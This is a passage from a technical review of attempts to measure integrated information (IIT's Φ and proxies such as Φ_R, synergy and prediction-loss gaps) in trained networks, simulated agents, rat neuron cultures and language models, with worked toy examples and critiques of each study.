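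The gap can even turn negative if the full model predicts less well than its inputs allow. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) trained 130-million-parameter transformers split across chips that shared only a fraction of their activations. With eight chips, the loss on new text was lowest when they shared 60% of their activations rather than all of them, so the fully connected model must have used its information less well. According to the paper, larger models trained on more text may behave differently.

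Xu and colleagues also proved limits on the error of estimates from a finite sample. For typical predictor families, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and a more complex family needs more data. These limits help control sampling error, but not the effect of the choice of family. To check that effect, one can repeat the measurement with larger and larger predictors and see whether the gap settles. If it doesn't, the result depends on the predictor at least as much as on the network.

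### Arbitrary coordinates

The gap also depends on which directions in the latent state count as units. Take two independent quantities, each of which keeps a fixed fraction of its present value and receives fresh Gaussian noise with a variance of 1:

x′ = 0.9x + noise
y′ = 0.1y + noise

Neither affects the other, so the gap between them is zero. Now describe the same system in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. The equations become

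u′ = 0.5u + 0.4v + noise
v′ = 0.4u + 0.5v + noise

The system is the same, and a forecaster who sees all of it predicts equally well in both descriptions. But u and v appear to influence each other. A forecaster who sees only u predicts u′ with an error variance of 1.27, compared with 1 for one who sees both, and the same holds for v. The gap is therefore ½ log₂(1.27 × 1.27), or about 0.35 bits. Because the noise in u and v is still uncorrelated, the whole gap counts as transfer entropy, so removing correlated noise would not reduce it.

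The same rotation can also hide integration. In a linear version of the copying pair, each quantity's next value is 0.9 times the other's present value, plus noise. After rotation, one new quantity is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the other by −0.9, again with noise, and neither affects the other.

| System and coordinates | Gap (bits) | Correlation between next states (bits) | Whole-minus-sum (bits) |
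|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pair, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent pair, rotated | 0.346 | 0.444 | −0.098 |
| Linear copying pair, original | 2.396 | 0 | 2.396 |
| Linear copying pair, rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for the coordinates with the smallest gap therefore does not solve the problem. That search would correctly give the independent pair a score of zero, but it would also give zero to the copying pair, which is the standard example of an integrated system.

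The example also shows how frozen and retrained cuts differ. The formula that Mayama and colleagues use for their model deletes the connections between parts without adjusting the rest. For u and v, it gives 0.72 bits, about twice the gap, because a retrained predictor would use the correlation between u and v to make up for part of the input it has lost.

Some networks do have natural coordinates. If each activation passes through its own nonlinear function, a rotation would generally change what the network does, so there is reason to treat single activations as the units. There is much less reason to do so for the main stream of activations in a transformer. Apart from details of a rescaling step, one can rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing any output. Good performance doesn't determine a single set of coordinates either. In *What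 Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that agents which do almost perfectly on the same suitable set of prediction tasks, and remember nothing unnecessary, have equivalent memories, but only up to an invertible recoding, which can mix coordinates in any way.

It seems reasonable to fix the units before measuring, justify the choice, and report how the gap changes under random rotations. These steps don't establish that the chosen units are the right ones. No published test seems to show how much real networks' scores vary under rotation.

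### Shared inputs

All the units in a network's latent state usually respond to the same input. This correlates the parts' next states and inflates the gap, much as the fresh shared coin toss did. The direct remedy is to give the input W to every forecaster:

gap given W = H(A′ | A, W) + H(B′ | B, W) − H(X′ | X, W)

For the shared toss, this gap is zero because every predictor now receives the toss as an input. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* applies a closely related formula to small simulated agents, with the agent's actions as the outside influence. It assumes that the parts' next states are independent once the previous state is known, so it would not remove correlations from sources left out of W.

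An environment can also carry information from one moment to the next. Half of the agents that Pigozzi and Levin trained used a feed-forward network, whose activations at one step have no internal connection to those at the next. Any dependence over time in those agents must pass through the environment or reflect its own regularity. The other half had a recurrent component and could carry information forward internally.

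When the input is included, a deterministic network's next state can be calculated exactly from its entire current state and the input. For continuous activations, the log loss then has no lower limit, and the gap can be infinite. Adding a little noise makes the gap finite, but its size then depends on the noise level. Once the noise is small compared with the influence between the parts, halving it adds about 1 bit per affected unit. Rounding the activations has a similar effect. Using one preset noise level for every network allows fair comparisons only if the networks' activations have comparable scales. Scoring a discrete output, such as the next token, avoids the infinite gap but measures dependence on the task instead.

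### Lopsided cuts

Without normalisation, the minimum partition tends to be one that isolates a single unit, as with Φ. In a network of 64 units, such a cut severs at most 126 one-way connections, while a cut into equal halves can sever up to 2,048.

The usual corrections work less well for continuous activations. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so dividing by it can give meaningless results. Dividing by the number of severable connections, as IIT 4.0 does, always gives a usable number, but the justification is a limit of 1 bit per connection, which holds only for two-state units. Allowing only equal halves, as Mediano and colleagues did, avoids normalisation, but it cannot find a natural division of 64 units into 10 and 54, and it still leaves about 9.2 × 10¹⁷ partitions to search.

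Whatever the correction, it helps to report the normalised loss alongside the raw loss, because the raw loss can jump when the selected partition changes. The lowest normalised loss has no such jumps if the loss at each partition varies smoothly.

Modularity research offers another way to propose partitions. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) starts from the Louvain algorithm, which groups units so that the connections within groups are stronger than chance would predict. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) scores the separation between two groups in recurrent networks from their weights and their correlations. Such scores take little compute, but they don't measure lost prediction, since a strong connection counts even if the signal it carries never changes. One can still compute the gap at a partition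 proposed this way. Apart from estimation error, its normalised loss can't be below the true minimum, so a value near zero is good evidence of a weak point, but a high value may only mean that the method proposed the wrong cut.

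## What has been measured in trained networks so far?

Most published measurements of integration in learning systems use quantities related to the prediction-loss gap, mainly Φ_R and whole-minus-sum information. Only one study covered here measures the gap itself, in simulated agents with at most four internal units.

### Agents small enough for IIT's own formulas

The earliest work evolved networks instead of training them. An animat is a simulated creature whose small control network changes by mutation and selection over many generations. According to *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Edlund and colleagues concluded in 2011 that integrated information increases with an animat's fitness, or success at its task. Pigozzi and Levin point out that this result came from a single task. In 2014 Albantakis and colleagues studied animats in environments of increasing complexity.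 Lundbak Olesen and colleagues reported in 2023 that over generations, animats become less surprised by their sensory input and their Φ rises. Within a single task, however, Mayama and colleagues note that surprise and Φ can be positively or negatively related from moment to moment.

The agents in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* learn during their own lifetimes. They drive around a racetrack and try to avoid touching the walls. Each agent has two wall sensors and four possible movements, and it predicts its next observation with a table of probabilities over two, three or four binary hidden units. One thousand agents of each size took 50,000 steps, and the researchers compared them from step 25,000 onwards. The agents learn by lowering their variational free energy. In this study, the free energy for a single observation is minus the logarithm of the probability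 the agent gave it, so the average free energy is the agent's log loss.

One of the four measures in the study, Φ_T, adds up how much the rest of the system helps to predict each unit. The model leaves no correlation between the units' next states once the whole previous state and the agent's action W are known, so this sum equals the prediction-loss gap given W, with every unit as a separate part:

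Φ_T = sum over units of H(Xᵢ′ | Xᵢ, W) − H(X′ | X, W)

Here Xᵢ is a unit's present state and Xᵢ′ is its next state. The researchers calculated Φ_T from the agent's own table of probabilities, without trained predictors whose errors could distort the result. Two units can be divided in only one way, so Φ_T is the gap at the minimum partition. With three or four units, separating all of them produces a larger gap than any other division, so Φ_T is only an upper limit on the gap at the minimum partition.

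Agents with lower free energy tended to have a higher Φ_T, and this relationship was strong for agents with four units and weaker for smaller ones. The Φ of IIT 3.0 showed a similar but weaker trend. The researchers also compared the official measures with log loss at single moments, which reflects how well the agents predicted. The correlations were between 0 and −0.3 for the Φ of IIT 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for the Φ of IIT 4.0, and around 0 for φ_s, the quantity IIT 4.0 uses to decide which systems are conscious.

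The result for Φ_T also needs some caution, because a general measure of statistical dependence among the agent's observations, actions and hidden units tracked free energy closely too. An agent can't predict its observations well if its hidden units have no connection with them, so good prediction requires some kind of dependence, but it doesn't obviously require the hidden units to depend on one another.

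Better prediction did not make the agents much better at driving either. Among agents with four units, the rank correlation between free energy and success at avoiding the walls was only −0.07. A few agents had very low free energy and almost no success, presumably because an agent stuck against a wall has little to predict. When all parts of the model had to be learned at once, the agents often ended up repeating one turn forever, so the researchers used sampled data to set the link between hidden units and observations.

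### Learning in recurrent agents and living neurons

Pigozzi and Levin worked with larger agents, whose latent states have 64 activations. Their six tasks range from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They used two architectures and two learning methods on each task, with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 240 training runs of a million steps each. They paused every run 21 times and recorded ten test episodes at each pause, for a total of 50,400 episodes. The paper gives the interval between pauses as 5,000 steps, but only 50,000 fits these numbers.

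Their printed formula for mutual information also lacks a logarithm. As printed, it gives two unrelated variables −0.5 nats of mutual information instead of zero. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) adapts their code and prints the formula with the logarithm, so the omission is probably a misprint and not an error in the calculations.

Pigozzi and Levin's main claim is that Φ_R early in training predicts how well an agent will eventually perform. They used a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to predict each run's final reward from data collected in the first fifth of the run. Φ_R alone gave better predictions in all six tasks than any one of five ordinary measures of the latent state, such as its entropy or effective dimension. The five measures together gave better predictions than Φ_R in four tasks, worse in one and about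 the same in one. Adding Φ_R to the five improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the others.

So Φ_R seems to carry some useful information that the usual descriptions lack, at least in half of the tasks. But each task had only 40 runs, ten for each combination of architecture and learning method. If some combinations earn more reward than others, Φ_R could predict reward just by indicating which combination produced a run. Comparing only runs from the same combination would rule this out, though ten runs is a very small sample.

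Pigozzi and Levin also tested whether Φ_R changes along with reward during training. They described the course of Φ_R by features such as its slope, spread and number of peaks, and reduced these to two numbers. They then scored how closely the change in these numbers over the whole run matched the direction associated with higher reward. A score of 1 means an exact match, and −1 means exactly the opposite direction.

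| Task | Alignment with reward over the whole run |
|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| Lunar Lander | 1.00 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.86 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

These alignment scores don't establish that Φ_R increased, because an agent could score high if its Φ_R became steadier, even if the average fell. Pae describes the earlier work as finding that Φ_R grows with training, which is more than the scores support. The scores for ordinary descriptions of the latent state did not differ significantly from those for Φ_R, and the alignment from one pause to the next was close to zero.

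Pae compared trained agents with untrained ones of the same architecture, a comparison that alignment scores leave out. The agents move around a grid with three zones that differ in how noisy the agents' observations are. They receive no reward and learn mainly by predicting their next observation. Each agent has a fast latent state of 16 activations, which encodes its current surroundings, and a slow one of 12 activations, which a recurrent component carries from step to step. Pae trained 30 agents from different seeds, recorded ten episodes from each, and calculated Φ_R much as Pigozzi and Levin had.

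In trained agents, Φ_R averaged 1.42 in the slow state and 0.011 in the fast one. Scrambling the order of the time steps reduced the slow state's value to 0.009, so the score depended on how the activations changed over time. But untrained agents scored 2.98, about twice the trained agents' slow-state average. The integration came from the recurrent architecture, and training reduced it.

Pae then looked at the score's components. Information can belong to one part, to the other, to both in duplicate, or only to both jointly. Sorting it this way at the present step and again at the next gives 16 components, nine of which add up to Φ_R. One of the nine runs from the whole to the whole, meaning that only both parts together provide the information and that it concerns only their joint future. Three others run from the whole to the parts.

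| Slow latent state | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_R | 2.98 | 1.42 |
| Whole to whole | −0.51 | 0.12 |
| Whole to parts | 3.41 | 1.22 |
| The other five components | 0.14 | 0.08 |

(The components don't add up exactly to Φ_R in the untrained agents because Pae summarised the total and the components in slightly different ways.)

In their text, Pigozzi and Levin define their measure as only the first two kinds of component, which would leave out five of the nine components. Those five contributed little in Pae's trained agents, so the difference in definition may not matter much in practice.

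Pae argues that learning reorganises integration, because the whole-to-whole component turns from negative to positive while the total falls. The shift is fairly consistent, as the component was positive on average in 22 of 30 trained agents and in 9 of 30 untrained ones. When Pae reversed the noise levels of the zones during an episode, the component stayed steady in trained agents but rose by 0.51 in untrained ones. The shift is harder to interpret, because a negative component is not an amount of information in any ordinary sense and the values depend on the chosen definition of duplicated information. Pae had also expected the total to rise, and finding a component that improves with training after the total fell is weaker evidence than predicting it beforehand would have been.

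The fall may also be due to the training objective, which penalised rapid changes in the slow latent state. Slow change alone may affect the score, regardless of what the agent has learned about its environment. Pae plans comparisons with equally smooth untrained dynamics, which would help to separate the two explanations.

Mayama and colleagues could follow the same networks throughout learning because they used living ones, 12 cultures of neurons from rat cortex, in 27 experiments. In each session, a culture received 256 patterns of pulses, spaced a second apart. The researchers converted the recorded activity into on and off states using seven time windows, from 1 to 64 milliseconds long, and kept the window that gave the highest Φ_R in each session. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates the result, but the rise and later fall of Φ_R also appeared at fixed window lengths.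 Average Φ_R was still somewhat higher in the last session than in the first (p = 0.041).

Φ_R correlated much more strongly with the size of the changes in the fitted model's estimates than with how accurately the cultures inferred the hidden sources of the pulses. Its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.38 and was negative in 7 of the 27 experiments. Its correlation with free energy averaged 0.36, so integration tended to be higher when the model explained the pulses worse. Φ_R and the changes in the estimates may both partly reflect how varied the neurons' responses were. The changes in the estimates were larger when responses were more varied, and electrodes with more varied responses also tended to belong to more integrated groups.

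Mayama and colleagues suggest that integration rises while connections strengthen and falls once responses have settled. They derived this pattern from a separate mathematical model, which they did not fit to the recordings, so the mechanism is possible but untested.

### Language models

Before measuring how integrated a language model is, researchers have to decide what counts as the system. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) chose attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts, they used the experts instead. They had the models answer prompts in six categories, recorded the size of each head's output over 100 generated tokens, and estimated synergy and redundancy for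 every pair of heads. Synergy is the information that only the pair together carries from one step to the next, and redundancy is the information that both carry in duplicate. They worked with pairs because a full decomposition over all the heads is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic relative to their redundancy, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. The same pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from many stages of training, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

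Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the attention heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. These differences average zero in any network, trained or untrained. The curves therefore show where in the network synergy is relatively high, but not whether total synergy rose or fell. This means they can't support the claim that training makes language models more integrated. The method also has no minimum partition, so it doesn't measure the loss from dividing the model.

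Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the model's output more than switching them off at random. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also harmed performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads did the least harm. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so some of the difference may come from damaging those layers rather than from synergy itself. Comparing heads within the same layer would separate the two effects.

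Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowing only half of its attention heads to change. When it learned from rewards for correct answers, updating the synergistic half improved its mathematics more than updating a random half, and much more than updating the redundant half. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They attribute this to memorisation, which they suggest can take place anywhere in the network. They ran each condition five times and, for learning from rewards, reported the best of each run's last few evaluations.

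In *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, Miyanishi and Mitani (2024) treated the text itself as the system. A transformer passes signals only forward while it computes a token, but each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so they used the chosen tokens as the system's successive states. They then trained GPT-2 Medium, a language model from 2019, both to predict text and to raise its whole-minus-sum information. They searched for the minimum partition with a general-purpose optimisation program and did not apply normalisation. Omitting it tends to favour lopsided cuts.

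The two aims moved together during training, but this was close to inevitable. The information that earlier text carries about the next token is that token's entropy minus the log loss, so if nothing else changes, whole-minus-sum information rises by one unit whenever the log loss falls by one. Miyanishi and Mitani found a slope of −0.92, close to the −1 that this arithmetic alone would produce.

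The integration scores were also negative. Miyanishi and Mitani take this as a sign that GPT-2 lacks the causal power to behave like a conscious agent. A simpler explanation is that the parts of a text share a lot of information, which whole-minus-sum information subtracts more than once. The negative scores also undermine their theoretical argument that raising integration should lower log loss. That argument relies on the information in the separate parts being negligible compared with that in the whole, but a negative score means that the parts' information adds up to more than the whole's.

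IIT's official formulas can handle only a small number of two-state units, so applying them to a language model requires drastic compression. *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) applied IIT 3.0 and 4.0 to sequences of internal representations that models produced while taking Theory of Mind tests, which ask what other people believe or intend. Li found no statistically significant indicators of consciousness. Either a positive or a negative result would be weak evidence about the models themselves, because a handful of units cannot preserve much of how thousands of activations affect one another.

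Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, built on Li's approach but used the result as a reward. They compressed each token's representation to four or five numbers and turned each number into a one or a zero, depending on whether it was above the average. They then counted how often each pattern followed every other and used the frequencies as a transition probability matrix. These frequencies describe only the sequences the model happened to produce, whereas IIT requires transition probabilities obtained by intervening on the system.

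Their main reward is intrinsic information, which measures how strongly the present state constrains the previous and next ones. Because it involves no partition, it doesn't measure integration. A model can earn this reward by making its output more predictable.

A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with both this reward and a reward for correct answers, wrote responses that were 27% shorter on a set of mathematics problems and 31% shorter on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at 89%. On GPQA it rose from 17% to 23%, but training with only the reward for correct answers raised it to 40%. In preliminary runs with a smaller model, Akbari and colleagues also tried rewarding Φ itself, which they could calculate for at most three units. Most of these runs shortened the responses, but less than training without any IIT reward did.

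### Training, performance and architecture

The studies differ so much in what they count as a unit, how they divide the system and what they measure that their numbers cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Units | Measure | Partition | Prediction-loss gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* | 2 to 4 hidden units | Φ_T, official Φ and φ_s | Every unit separate for Φ_T | Yes, for Φ_T |
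| Pigozzi and Levin | 64 activations | Φ_R | Fiedler vector, parts averaged | No, a relative |
| Pae | 12 or 16 activations | Φ_R | Fiedler vector, parts averaged | No, a relative |
| Mayama and colleagues | Up to about 900 electrodes | Φ_R between pairs | Cut through the weakest links | No, a relative |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads or experts | Synergy and redundancy between pairs | None | No, a relative |
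| Miyanishi and Mitani | Tokens | Whole-minus-sum information | Optimisation program, no normalisation | No, a relative |
| Li | Compressed representations | IIT 3.0 and 4.0 | IIT's own | No, official formulas |
| Akbari and colleagues | 4 or 5 compressed dimensions | Intrinsic information | None | No, and no integration |

Only two of these studies report how the amount of integration changed with training. It fell by about half in Pae's agents, while in the neuron cultures it rose and then partly fell back. Neither result supports a general rule that networks become more integrated as they learn.

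The findings on integration and performance conflict. Racetrack agents with lower free energy had more integration, while in the neuron cultures integration was on average higher when free energy was higher. Both findings can be correct, because the first compares different agents and the second follows single cultures over time. Similarly, people who exercise more may have lower resting heart rates, even though everyone's heart beats faster during exercise.

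The evidence for an effect of architecture is stronger, though it comes mostly from Pae's small agents. Having a recurrent component affected the score far more than training did. This is partly true by construction, since a latent state that carries nothing forward provides little information about its own future. Pigozzi and Levin found no significant difference in alignment scores between feed-forward and recurrent agents, but those scores don't measure the amount of integration.

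There is also no reason to expect training to always change integration in the same direction. An untrained recurrent network usually has random connections among all its units, so its parts already affect one another. Suppose such a network learns to simulate two coins, with one group of units for each. If the coins turn over independently, the groups don't have to exchange information, and training can weaken the links between them. If each coin copies the other, the simulation requires that exchange, so training has to preserve or strengthen it. None of these studies measured the gap before and after training on two tasks that differ only in this respect, though doing so with a small network would take fairly little compute.

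## Does a high proxy score show that Φ is high?

A score from a trained network matters for IIT only if a high score makes a high φ_s or Φ more likely. There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The most general is that nobody knows how much the score can differ from φ_s or Φ.

### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues argue that no measure now used on brain data should be called an approximation to Φ. They say one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and someone can calculate the largest possible difference between them. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense, because physicists can calculate how far a rocket could stray from its Newtonian path. Gross domestic product carries some information about living standards but doesn't approximate them, because no formula connects the two.

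The same number can approximate one quantity and be a proxy for another. As data accumulate, transfer entropy calculated from two EEG channels converges on the value that endless recordings of those channels would give, but it is only a proxy for the flow of information between the underlying brain regions. Similarly, a prediction-loss gap can approximate a network's stochastic interaction as closely as one likes, given enough data and good predictors, but its distance from φ_s remains unknown.

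A high proxy score can't show that a brain's Φ is high, because the brain's memory and continuous quantities leave Φ undefined. A small network of two-state units does have a definite φ_s, so the argument there lacks only a useful bound relating φ_s to the proxy score.

Researchers who work on IIT use the word "approximation" more loosely. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2022 commentary by Tononi, Boly and colleagues, *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, as an example. In the research proposal *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay, Tononi and colleagues accept that Φ_E, Φ* and Φ_G can provide "practical approximations". They add that nobody has systematically validated these measures against φ_s and that the measures cannot reliably test the theory, so their disagreement with Barrett and colleagues is mostly about the label. They propose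 calculating φ_s exactly in small networks, measuring the error of faster estimates, and extrapolating that error to larger networks. This would be useful, but the extrapolation would not bound the error in larger networks, and small cases can be badly misleading, as Mayeux's rings show.

A missing bound leaves open the possibility that proxies follow φ_s closely anyway. Small examples show that they don't always.

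### Visited states and possible states

Proxies usually weight states by how often the system enters them, while IIT gives every state equal weight, including states the system enters only when forced. The difference can matter even in a network of three units.

Suppose A and B each copy C's previous state without error, while C copies A's previous state with reliability 0.9 and does not depend on B. B has no effect on A or C, so cutting its outputs changes nothing, and the trio's φ_s is zero.

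In a second network, A and B still copy C, but C now responds to both. C turns on with probability 0.9 if both were on, 0.1 if both were off, and 0.5 if they differed. Every cut removes some influence. With all three units on, the trio's φ_s is 0.16 ibits under the 2023 formulas and 0.15 with the cap.

The two networks behave identically when left alone. A and B always match after the first step, because both copy the same unit, so C never responds to a mismatch. Any measure calculated from recordings therefore gives both networks the same score. The prediction-loss gap at the weakest two-part division is 1 bit for each.

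The unintegrated network scores so high partly because the gap adds up influence in both directions, whereas φ_s is zero if either direction is missing. Using the smaller of the two transfer entropies instead would give both networks a score of zero, because B's state adds no information beyond A's state, but zero is wrong for the second network. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to set A on and B off. C then turns on 90% of the time in the first network and 50% of the time in the second.

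*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes how two systems can match in input–output behaviour, or even in how each moves as a whole from state to state, and still differ in φ_s because their components interact differently.

The weighting also changes the size of a score when the system visits every state. In one example pair, each unit turns on with probability 0.9 if the other was on and 0.01 if the other was off. When the pair runs on its own, each unit is on about 9% of the time, and the gap is 0.65 bits. If an experimenter starts the pair equally often in every state, the gap is 1.44 bits.

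Researchers can run this kind of experiment on trained networks, though not on brains. However, under IIT a network's responses to all combinations of activations count equally, and most combinations never occur in training. The network's responses to those may depend more on arbitrary details of its weights than on anything it has learned.

### Identical predictions, different integration

In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Katsuaki Tanabe proves that two networks can assign the same probability to every next state even when φ_s is positive for one and zero for the other. Each unit in these networks copies one unit with reliability r, and no two units copy the same one, so the wiring forms either a single ring or several separate rings. The smallest possible ring is a unit that copies itself.

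When every unit is on, the forecast is the same for every wiring of a given size and reliability, as it was for the two units that copied either each other or themselves. But a network with several rings has a φ_s of zero as a whole, because a cut between rings loses nothing, while any cut through a single ring breaks at least one connection.

With three units and a reliability of 0.75, the single ring has a φ_s of 0.49 ibits. If instead two of the units copy each other and the third copies itself, the three units together have a φ_s of zero. But that network still contains an integrated pair, the two units that copy each other, whose φ_s of 0.66 ibits is higher than the ring's.

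For a single ring of n units, all on, Tanabe obtains

φ_s = min{ 2rⁿ log₂(2r), −n log₂ r }

The second term is the cap. The 2 in the first term is there because the minimum partition always breaks exactly two of the ring's connections. Each broken connection costs the same amount, so the search comes down to breaking as few connections as possible relative to the number that the cut could sever. A cut that breaks one connection can sever at most n²/4, which gives a ratio of at least 4/n². Dividing the ring into three arcs, with lengths in the proportions 2 : 3 : 2, allows a cut that breaks two connections and could sever about 4n²/7, for a ratio of about 3.5/n². Breaking three or more never brings the ratio below about 4.3/n². In a ring of seven, for example, the best cut through one connection could sever 12 and the best cut through two could sever 28. (In a pair, the cut that breaks both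 connections wins only on the tie-breaking rule.)

As a ring of n units grows, the reliability that gives the highest φ_s approaches 1, roughly as 1 − 0.69/n. At that reliability, the chance that all the units stay on for another step approaches one half. The highest φ_s approaches 1 ibit but never reaches it.

| Units in the ring | Best reliability | Highest φ_s (ibits) | Information about the next state (bits) |
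|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.89 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.94 | 6.60 |

The last column is the mutual information between present and next states, with all present states equally likely. It grows almost 15-fold from the smallest ring to the largest, while φ_s grows by about a quarter. It is also the same for every wiring at a given size and reliability, although only one in n of the possible wirings of n units is a single ring. With ten units, the other 90% of wirings have a φ_s of zero as a whole, yet their present states predict their next states just as well as the ring's do.

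This is strong evidence against inferring integration from predictive accuracy or from a forecast made in one state. Tanabe does not test the prediction-loss gap, so the result does not count against it. When left to run, the three-unit networks visit all eight states equally often. Under that distribution, at a reliability of 0.75, the gap at the weakest division is 0.38 bits for the single ring and zero for the pair with a separate self-copying unit, so the gap ranks these two networks correctly.

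### How much evidence a claim about φ_s needs

He and colleagues ask what experiment could establish the claim that φ_s exceeds some value, with only a small risk α of asserting it when it is false, whatever the system's mechanism. Their answer depends on an information distance D, the average evidence per trial, in nats, that the best mix of available experiments gives for the true mechanism over the rival that is hardest to exclude. The rivals are all the mechanisms that would make the claim false.

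If D is zero, they prove, more data never helps, and no valid test can assert the claim more often than the error rate α. If D is positive, a test that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs, on average,

number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

For an error rate of 5%, the numerator is about 3. In the three-unit example, passive recordings give a D of zero for the claim that the trio is integrated, because an unintegrated network produces the same recordings. Setting A on and B off yields about 0.51 nats per trial if the network is integrated, so roughly six trials could distinguish it from its unintegrated counterpart, though ruling out every unintegrated network would take more trials.

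He and colleagues build a similar pair from four noisy units each. The recurrent network has a φ_s of 0.28 bits and the feed-forward chain has none, but at the delay when the response appears, their outputs depend on the input in exactly the same way. Comparing input with output at that delay therefore cannot show that the recurrent network is integrated, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials, and recording all four reaches those odds after about four. For any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart whose output depends on the input in the same way. Critics of IIT use this fact in what they call the unfolding argument.

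Recordings of only some units can also fail to determine φ_s, however long they are. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, the recorded data depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities, where fidelity is 0 for a unit that responds at random and 1 for one that never errs. Raising one fidelity and lowering the other while keeping their product fixed can change φ_s without changing the data, which leaves about a third of its value undetermined. Intervening once on a hidden unit removes this ambiguity.

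With full access, the remaining obstacle is the jumps in φ_s. On the high side of one jump, φ_s exceeded the claimed threshold of 0.5 bits by about 0.39 bits, yet D shrank with the square of the network's distance from the jump. Over the range that He and colleagues simulated, their formula gives a minimum of about 3,200 trials farthest from the jump and 13 million nearest it. The simulated tests took 8 to 14 times the minimum. They also sampled 6,000 networks in which every true claim held by a margin of at least 0.13 bits. The 99th-percentile number of trials needed to establish the claim was 880 times the median.

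By this standard, a high proxy score is evidence of a high φ_s only to the extent that networks with a low φ_s would be unlikely to produce the same data. No published proxy score for a trained network seems to include this check.

### Software and hardware

Even if someone calculated φ_s exactly from a network's latent state, the result would still describe the wrong system, according to IIT. IIT assigns its quantities to physical systems, and an activation in a trained network is normally a number in a computer's memory.

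Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* that a computer can reproduce everything an integrated system does without being integrated itself. In their example, a model computer of 117 units simulates an integrated system of four units. Some of the computer's units hold the simulated state, others store the four-unit system's transition table, and a selector switch (multiplexer) combines the two to find the next state. A clock then lets the computer update the stored state, so each simulated step takes eight computer steps.

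The computer simulates the target's sequence of states, but the computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero. It breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Findlay and colleagues then chose a target with different internal rules. The target's cause–effect structure changed substantially, while the computer's stayed simple and much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units did not remove the difference between the two structures. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues attribute this partly to bottlenecks, the few components through which all influence must pass, and partly to a mismatch between the units that IIT picks out in the computer and the functions the computer performs. Enlarging the computer until it could simulate any target would not remove either feature.

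*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) similarly predicts that a physical computer would split into many pieces whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had predicted a very low Φ for digital computers because each transistor depends on only a tiny fraction of the others. That reason is weak by itself, because each unit in Tanabe's ring depends on just one other unit and the ring is still integrated. The bottlenecks better explain why a computer's Φ would be low.

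The example is limited because a model with 117 units is much simpler than a modern processor. Nobody has calculated φ_s for a real chip, and it may have no definite value for a chip, just as for a brain. The target and the computer also follow one fixed sequence of states with no randomness, so with the cap the integrated target would also score zero at that level of description. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues plan to introduce randomness into both a target and its simulator. They limit their conclusion to conventional stored-program computers and want to test neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and their connections more directly.

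If IIT is right that φ_s depends on the hardware, a proxy score computed from a network's latent state can't show whether the machine's φ_s is high or low. The same trained network could run on a laptop and on a neuromorphic chip with identical activations at every step. The prediction-loss gap would be the same on both, but φ_s might be very different.

Functionalists reject this reasoning. They hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks the relevant organisation. They agree that an observer's interpretation of a machine's states is not enough. The states must be physical distinctions that make a difference to the machine, respond lawfully to interventions and determine what it does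 next.

Kanai and Ma give the example of a machine with two one-bit registers. At each step, the first takes the second's value, and the second takes the first's value, flipped if an input is on. Overwriting a register changes everything that follows, just as it would in the simulated system, so they say the machine really has that system's organisation. A lookup table that only stores the right output for every sequence of inputs has no register to overwrite. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any machine with the same organisation shares the system's conscious properties, whatever people call it.

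Activations in a trained network seem to qualify as physical distinctions in this sense, because a researcher can overwrite one in memory and see later activations change. Kanai and Ma do not claim that current digital systems have the organisation that consciousness would require.

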